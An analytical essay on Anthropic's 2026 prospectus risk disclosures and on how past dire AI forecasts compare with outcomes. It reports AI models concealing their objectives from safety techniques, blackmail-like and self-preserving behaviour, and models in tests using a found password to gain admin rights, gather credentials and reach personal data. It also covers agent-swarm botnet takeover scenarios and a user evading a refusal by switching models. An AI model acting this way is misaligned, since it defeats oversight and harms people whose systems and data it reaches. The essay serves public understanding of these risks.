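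Anthropic could mention or omit the risk of human extinction with little financial consequence, apart from the effect of press coverage. Nobody would be alive to sue, and the risk is a poor reason to pay less for the shares because investors would lose safer assets, such as government bonds, too. Liability matters much more for smaller disasters, such as a model damaging a customer's systems or a government banning a model, because shareholders could sue over their losses. If lawyers wrote the prospectus with lawsuits in mind, it should describe these smaller disasters bluntly and be vaguer about extinction.

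### The risk factors

Anthropic made the prospectus public on October 26, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence in full. In it, Anthropic says concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence contains no probability or date. Its wording is much blander than Semafor's September parody of the forthcoming risk factors, in which management considered the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

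Anthropic also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of misalignment, badly specified goals or self-preservation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that AI agents may soon work faster than human reviewers can follow.

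Anthropic then applies this to its own laboratory, where its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of the research, including safety research. A misaligned model could spoil that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. This is the standard worry about recursive self-improvement. If a model with a hidden fault helps write the tests for its successor, the tests may miss the same fault.

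Anthropic says that its success depends on offering the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. As Mills notes, critics have long warned that a company answering to shareholders would face this conflict.

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. In September Dario Amodei described a swarm of agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand before the share sale at $131 billion. If both figures are about right, Anthropic could cause more harm than it could pay for, and the threat of lawsuits would deter it less than the harm would justify.

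The most informative passages describe things that have already happened, because a lawyer can add a hypothetical danger to any filing but has no reason to invent an incident. Anthropic tells investors that people have circumvented its safeguards, and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to someone developing chemical or biological weapons. It also says that its models broke into real systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic acknowledges, too, that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

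The length of the risk factors impressed many reporters. They fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28 percent (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company and went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15 percent, for risk factors that also covered rockets and satellites. Axios counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in Meta's.

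But length is a weak measure of candour. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover staff retention, local opposition to data centres and the risk of renting too much computing power. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for alarming people, wrote 50,400 words. Meta went public in 2012, and a 2017 study by Dyer and colleagues found that American companies' annual reports had been growing longer and more repetitive.

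### Candid or muted

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz instead concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The table compares passages from the filing with what Anthropic and its staff have said elsewhere.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
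|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Hubinger: more than 10 percent within a decade |
| Controlling much stronger models | Safety measures may fall behind abilities | Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence |
| Harm by autonomous agents | Could happen at scale without human intervention | Amodei: a swarm could take over machines across the internet within 6 to 12 months |
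| AI doing AI research | Models do a growing share | August risk report: research is faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| Today's safeguards | Incomplete; people have got around them | August risk report: likely or somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Break-ins during tests | No evidence that models pursued goals beyond their tasks | September assessment: misaligned and reckless |

Mowshowitz's best evidence is that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, saying that concerns "have been raised" without identifying who holds them. It describes the benefits in the first person: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the economy. Hubinger had also used "believe" about the risk, writing that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

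The wording could be innocent, since Anthropic's staff disagree about the odds and a lawyer would hesitate to write "we believe" before a claim that the company could not support in court. Anthropic also did not have to include the words "within our organization", and a more timid drafter would have attributed the concern to outsiders. But a reader of that sentence would not guess that Hubinger and Amodei had publicly given such high odds.

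In August, Anthropic argued at length that its current safeguards would probably hold, but in its October prospectus it told investors that they were incomplete and might fail. The two statements are compatible, since an incomplete safeguard can still stop most disasters. Liability would explain the change of emphasis, because shareholders could sue over a failed safeguard, which gave the company's lawyers a reason to mention the risk.

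Anthropic gave investors specific facts about the break-ins but presented them favorably. According to Mills, the passage for investors includes the reassuring finding that the models had not tried to evade oversight, but omits Anthropic's September conclusion that the models had been reckless.

In its prospectus, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as both a danger and a plan. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for it, as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. That supports the MisAnthropic Statement's complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improvement while selling it to investors. Anthropic may sincerely hold both views, but a shareholder who accepts the business plan has a reason to want more self-improvement, which Amodei has asked Congress to slow down.

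Mowshowitz also thought the filing understated what Anthropic would give up for safety. He took the filing to mean that the company would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry did. The January delay, which Anthropic announced ten days after the offering was due to close, suggests he was right about the understatement.

### What the warnings cost

Anthropic told investors that its outspokenness could hurt its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company said its positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company said it still expected to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

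This counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are pure marketing. But risk factors list only what could hurt a company, so they cannot show whether the warnings help the company overall. Ortutay observes that Anthropic tries to attract business customers by emphasising its caution, and that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways its main selling point.

The dispute with the Pentagon is firmer evidence because Anthropic lost business over a limit on how people use its models, though the dispute doesn't concern superhuman AI. In February, after Anthropic refused to permit every lawful military use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic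 in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could harm its reputation whoever wins.

### What other companies disclose

Ordinary companies have only recently begun to treat AI as a risk. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by American companies and found that the share naming AI among their risks rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. Some of this is boilerplate, since 26 percent of companies in 2024 named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their own business.

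The same happened in Britain. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had an AI model classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but the researchers counted only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that they described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a given date. Most of the other reports that mentioned AI risk only named an area of risk, such as regulation. The 4.3 percent is approximate, because one person checked a sample of the model's work and the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

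Only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that specific disclosures may expose a company to lawsuits or alarm its investors. Compared with those reports, Anthropic's description of a model using a stolen password is very unusual.

Companies mention the gravest dangers least. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages from 50 companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and found no disclosure of dangerous capabilities. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose head signed the extinction statement. The biggest technology companies tended to attribute social harms to other people's misuse of AI. Meta, for example, told investors that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with the technology.

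*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI risks that 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledged in public with the judgements of 272 experts. It covers ethics principles, governance documents and other public material as well as filings. The experts placed dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, and races that sacrifice safety among the most severe risks, but almost no company acknowledged them. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 percent misalignment. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because both were still private when it was drawn in December 2025.

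Anthropic's prospectus covers all of these. It mentions models that help with weapons or conceal their aims, the concentration of wealth and power within and between countries, and commercial pressure that pushes development ahead of safety work. So Mills is right by the standard of what listed companies normally tell their shareholders, and Mowshowitz is right by the standard of what Anthropic's own staff believe. The contrast with Alphabet arises partly because companies have to disclose only what is material to their investors, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, while Anthropic sells little except AI.

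OpenAI would make a better comparison, but its prospectus is not yet public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Its lawyers can now read Anthropic's wording, and they would find it hard to leave out existential risk, because a shareholder's lawyer would ask why a competitor with similar technology had mentioned it. A similar sentence from OpenAI would therefore reveal little about what its leaders believe. Leaving the risk out would reveal more, as would a sentence that begins "we believe".

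### The share sale

None of the warnings stopped investors from buying. Anthropic (2026) set the price on November 18 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had also enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

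Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and the shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, although American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That close valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The $1.5 trillion that many outlets reported at the lower offer price also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for instance to staff with options. With those shares included, the closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

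In the video Anthropic made for investors, Amodei said that AI could create "an age of miracles" if the company did this right, but that it had to manage the risks carefully (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). We can't tell from the demand for shares which half of that message investors believed. Someone who thought extinction quite likely could still have bought shares, since they would pay off only if it didn't happen. The doubts professionals voiced that week were mostly ordinary investment concerns. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was too high for his firm, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors.

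## How dire forecasts compare with outcomes

Several of the executives' warnings came with dates, and some of those dates have passed. Nobody checks the warnings as often as people who bought Anthropic's shares can check whether they paid too much, which is every trading day.

### Rules for keeping score

Scoring a forecast fairly requires the speaker's exact words, the date, the deadline, any probability given, and a source for what happened. The exact words matter because forecasts change as people repeat them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, reports that Minsky denied saying it and that the article got other basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. Many genuine forecasts were also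 overconfident. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

Forecasts of AI capabilities should be scored separately from forecasts of harm, because AI may become able to help with an attack that nobody attempts or that precautions prevent. Many warnings are also too vague for any outcome to prove them wrong. For example, Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*).

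The forecasts in the table are specific enough to score, at least roughly. None gave a numerical probability, though Elon Musk's "for sure" implies one near 100%.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Did the capability arrive? | Did the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | AI that persuades and misleads voters is a serious concern for the 2024 US election | November 2024 | Partly | Little sign of it |
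| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that AI could supply every missing step towards a biological attack, without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | Not for novices in mid-2025; unclear in 2026 | No known attack |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | No | None forecast |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Late | None forecast |
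| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Open | Not by May 2026 |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence "next year for sure", at the latest | End of 2026 | Almost certainly not | None forecast |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Yes, and far more | None forecast |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open | Open |

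### Biological weapons

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing that July, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that existing models could fill in some of the hard-to-find steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the rest "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

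The spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* doesn't contain the condition. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* also omits it, reducing the forecast to a fear that AI could create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years".

The best test so far ran from June to August 2025, just as Amodei's window opened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

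Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So the models probably helped a little, but may not have helped at all.

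The filters were off, so Anthropic's guardrails cannot explain this result. In mid-2025 the models did not supply all the missing pieces to a beginner. But Amodei had warned more broadly about widening the range of people who could carry out an attack. That range would include trained biologists, and the trial did not test them.

Newer models may do better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that many of the failures came from unworkable plans, though many readers had blamed a lack of hands-on skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials for one DNA-assembly task, 27 used the wrong fragments and another 4 used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models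 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The forecast failed for novices at the early end of its window, and may or may not have come true by the late end. Repeating the trial with current models could show which.

No known biological attack has involved help from AI. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research done with its models, including attempts to make bird flu spread more easily between people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to tell whether any of this work belonged to a weapons programme. The researchers might just have wanted the best tools. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, but writes that the world still has time to prevent AI-enabled weapons.

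Harm also depends on how many people try to cause it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials were preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, but Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, finds that terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people. A model could pass every biology test and still not lead to an attack for years. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between such tests and an estimate of real-world risk. Amodei seems to have thought the danger was still ahead in June 2026, a month before his forecast window closed, when he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks of models like Mythos.

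### Elections, code and jobs

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people, with an election due the following year. In January 2024 a robocall did use a clone of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024, and OpenAI reported that the covert campaigns it caught had little reach.

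Both companies had an interest in finding little harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had no products to defend, looked at 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. None of these counts covers a model persuading one person at a time in conversation, which is what Altman mainly described. Altman named no particular outcome, so nobody can call his warning false, but there was little evidence afterwards that AI had swung the election.

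Amodei made a bolder forecast about code in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of it in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post that scores forecasts, calls this "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of who did the work. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He could make that defence because he had not originally said whose code he meant, though "the code" sounded like everybody's. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so for them the forecast seems to have been early rather than wrong.

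In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A year later, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared share sales that could value each at about $1 trillion, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that both men had retreated. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" to expect AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, but added that it still might. Amodei now said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the other 10 percent and get far more done.

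The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* and Rogelberg both describe Amodei's original forecast as covering half of all white-collar jobs. They omit the words "entry-level", which makes both the forecast and his retreat from it sound much more extreme.

The evidence in May 2026 supported the calmer view of AI's effect on jobs. The Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change since ChatGPT came out in the mix of occupations, or in how long people in the most exposed jobs stayed unemployed. The Decoder cites another study that found the slump among coders and writers began before ChatGPT. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by late May, a pace that would more than double the 2025 total of 124,000. Some of them blamed AI, but a company that hired too many people has reason to blame AI instead.

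The timing looks convenient, since a company about to sell shares has little to gain from public fear of job losses. But the original forecast also served both companies' interests, because a product that can do half the work of a junior office is worth a great deal. The data are enough to explain Altman's change of mind. They explain Amodei's less well, because his forecast ran to 2030 and one quiet year hardly tested it. But he was not silent on the subject before the share sale. In September, two months earlier, he again listed "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI.

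### Musk's dates and the swarm warning

Musk's forecasts have missed more clearly. In 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The second forecast runs until December 31, but AI is still far from being smarter than every human at everything. Musk was raising money for an AI company when he made both forecasts, and both overestimated AI progress, which suited the company.

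It is too early to judge the warning about agent swarms. Amodei wrote that he worried a more capable swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines under the hijacker's control.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) asked security specialists about that forecast, and they disagreed. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power, which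 someone can monitor, cut off or at least charge for. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". Most of these people work for companies that sell security, so they have no obvious reason to play the threat down.

Dhamani asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and the forecast can't be scored until someone answers. Amodei also wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, so the forecast might come true without anyone noticing. The damage figure is easier to check. NotPetya, possibly the worst cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 by the White House's estimate, and "hundreds of billions" would be at least 20 times as much. Amodei could make the capability forecast testable by naming a threshold before March, such as agents controlling ten million machines for a week, and letting outsiders check on a sealed network whether agents can reach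 it.

### Where progress and incidents came sooner than expected

Companies have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof found with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. OpenAI's forecast was too cautious by about two years, even though the company had a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate what its models would discover.

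Some forecasts that look foolish at their deadline look better a year later. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false one person's forecast, made with 60 percent confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares two surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 the typical respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 a similar group expected this in 2037. Someone who had used the 60 percent forecast as a rough guide to the near future would have been better prepared than someone who had trusted the experts.

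The 2022 group also forecast easier tasks badly. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the survey's 32 milestones, all sooner than the group expected. Independent judges credited ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, with five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The 2016 group had done much better, predicting six milestones too early and six too late. But its members' dates for human-level AI varied widely with the wording of the question. They said 2061 when it was about tasks and 2138 when it was about occupations.

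Amodei misjudged the order of events as well as their dates. In his 2023 testimony, he expected large-scale misuse of AI, especially in biology, within two to three years. He put difficulty in controlling autonomous systems in a later, undated group of risks that extended to extinction. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, four days short of three years after the hearing. The attack did little damage and was far less serious than extinction, but it came before any known AI-assisted biological attack. Amodei's mistake is consistent with a company's incentive to understate how poorly it controls its models. But an honest forecaster could easily have made the same mistake, because the chatbots of 2023 could hardly act on their own.

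### Forecasters with less to sell

If company interests distort forecasts, people outside the companies should do better. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025, most of them made at the start of that year in a survey by AI Digest. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so the sample was not neutral. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something like extinction.

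| Question about 2025 | When asked | Middle forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high"? | "Medium" | 30% chance | Yes |
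| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This unusually excitable group's forecasts were close for mathematics, slightly too high for software repair, and too low for hacking, biological risk and revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from a figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that an up-to-date figure would still have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion.

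Many forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. This is weak evidence against the theory that companies understate dangers, though a high hacking score is also good advertising. The biological rating is harder to explain as advertising, since it obliges OpenAI to add safeguards and makes few customers more eager to buy. But OpenAI chose the rating, and raising it does not prove that a novice could now make a weapon.

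*2025 in AI predictions* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Of the 12 forecasts it scores, only one was plainly right, the sceptic Gary Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four tasks on an agreed list. The conclusions differ mainly because the two sources drew on different people. The post collects quotable forecasts, which people who expect little to happen seldom make. AI Digest asked all its respondents the same questions, including people who would never have posted a forecast. Executives' best-known statements are a similarly skewed sample, because journalists repeat the alarming ones.

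Forecasts made during 2025 about the following year have mostly underestimated AI progress where someone has measured the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected the length of task that AI can complete to double about every 170 days. METR estimated that length at about an hour in March 2025. At Greenblatt's rate, it would have reached roughly 12 hours by November 2026. METR's estimate for the best public models that month was up to 27 hours, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. Greenblatt had no model to sell, and although he worried about AI, he expected slower progress than METR found.

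### Why survival says little about extinction

Humanity's survival in the more than three years since the extinction statement of May 2023 is only weak evidence that the risk from AI is low. Suppose someone is evenly split between thinking that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction each decade and thinking that the chance is 0.1 percent. If the risk is steady, the chance of surviving three years was 96.9 percent in the first case and 99.97 percent in the second. Survival was almost certain either way, so this person's confidence in the higher risk should fall only from 50 to about 49 percent (96.9 divided by the sum of the two figures). It would take about 210 years without extinction to bring it down to 10 percent.

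Years without a catastrophe do count against more extreme forecasts, and anyone who said that AI would certainly kill everyone by 2025 was wrong. Someone who was evenly split between a 90 percent risk per decade and a 0.1 percent risk should, after the same three years, lower their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 33 percent.

Survival is even weaker evidence against most of these warnings than the calculation suggests, because the danger they describe is not constant over time. Hubinger, for example, was worried about superhuman AI, which nobody has built yet. Even if he is right, three years without such a system carried no risk from it. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, so any such forecast that people can check will have failed.

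People can learn more from smaller events. Suppose an incident like the Hugging Face attack is twice as likely if the risk is high. It should then raise the same person's confidence in the higher risk from 49 to 66 percent, a much larger change than the three quiet years produced. A sceptic could look at the same incident and argue that it was about equally likely either way, because, as Sabin notes, the attack began in a hacking test with the safety filters turned off.

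### Whether the companies have cried wolf

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The complaint combines two claims, that people may stop paying attention after false alarms and that false alarms are evidence against the danger.

Good evidence from another field supports the claim about listeners. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which were false alarms at the time. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than they otherwise would have. Excessive warnings about AI could do similar damage. Forecasters still issued tornado warnings, because a warning that is right a quarter of the time is worth having if people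 only need to go down to the basement. An equally reliable warning about AI would support precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as outside testing, but would be a much weaker reason to ban the technology.

Critics often treat warnings and calls for regulation as forecasts of disaster. OpenAI never said that GPT-2, the usual example of a false alarm, would end the world. The extinction statement gave no date, and Amodei's 2023 testimony described a conditional risk. In January 2026 Amodei blamed sensational social media accounts for the excesses of 2023 and 2024 and thought a backlash had been inevitable. That explanation understates executives' responsibility, since two of the clearest failed predictions in the table are Musk's and another is Amodei's own.

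People who argue that the danger of superhuman AI is exaggerated usually say that people also feared trains and electricity, which turned out fine. Some Victorian doctors did think the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but they did not expect trains to kill everyone. Electricity is a closer comparison. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, backed public electrocutions of animals to show how dangerous his competitor's alternating current was. He exaggerated for gain, but overhead wires really were killing people in New York. His campaign also resembles a company warning about a careless rival more than one warning about its own product.

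Examples like these are easy to pick. Someone who wanted the opposite lesson could choose asbestos or leaded petrol, which public health scientists warned about in 1925. Nobody appears to have compiled a full dataset of past warnings about new technologies, with what each person predicted, whether they were building the technology, what precautions followed and what happened. The nearest thing may be a 2013 European Environment Agency review, which examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and classified only four as actual false alarms. The others included real risks, unsettled scientific questions and scares that never led to regulation. The agency favours precaution, and chemicals are not much like superhuman AI, so the review can't be used to estimate how likely Amodei or Altman is to be right. It does suggest that people's memory of false alarms is unreliable.

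A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before January 1, 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded the danger had been a myth. The programmers could reply that their repairs had prevented the failures. But Italy and some other countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. They benefited from software that others had repaired, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that some of the money spent on repairs was wasted.

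AI companies could excuse any failed forecast by saying that precautions prevented the harm, so that claim needs to be checked against cases where nobody took the precaution. Hong and colleagues did this for biology by testing mid-2025 models with their filters off, and the models still made little difference. Real cases could provide another check. Gounder describes a group that asked Claude for help with research on making the chikungunya virus more dangerous. When Claude refused, the group took the request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has not said whether that model answered.
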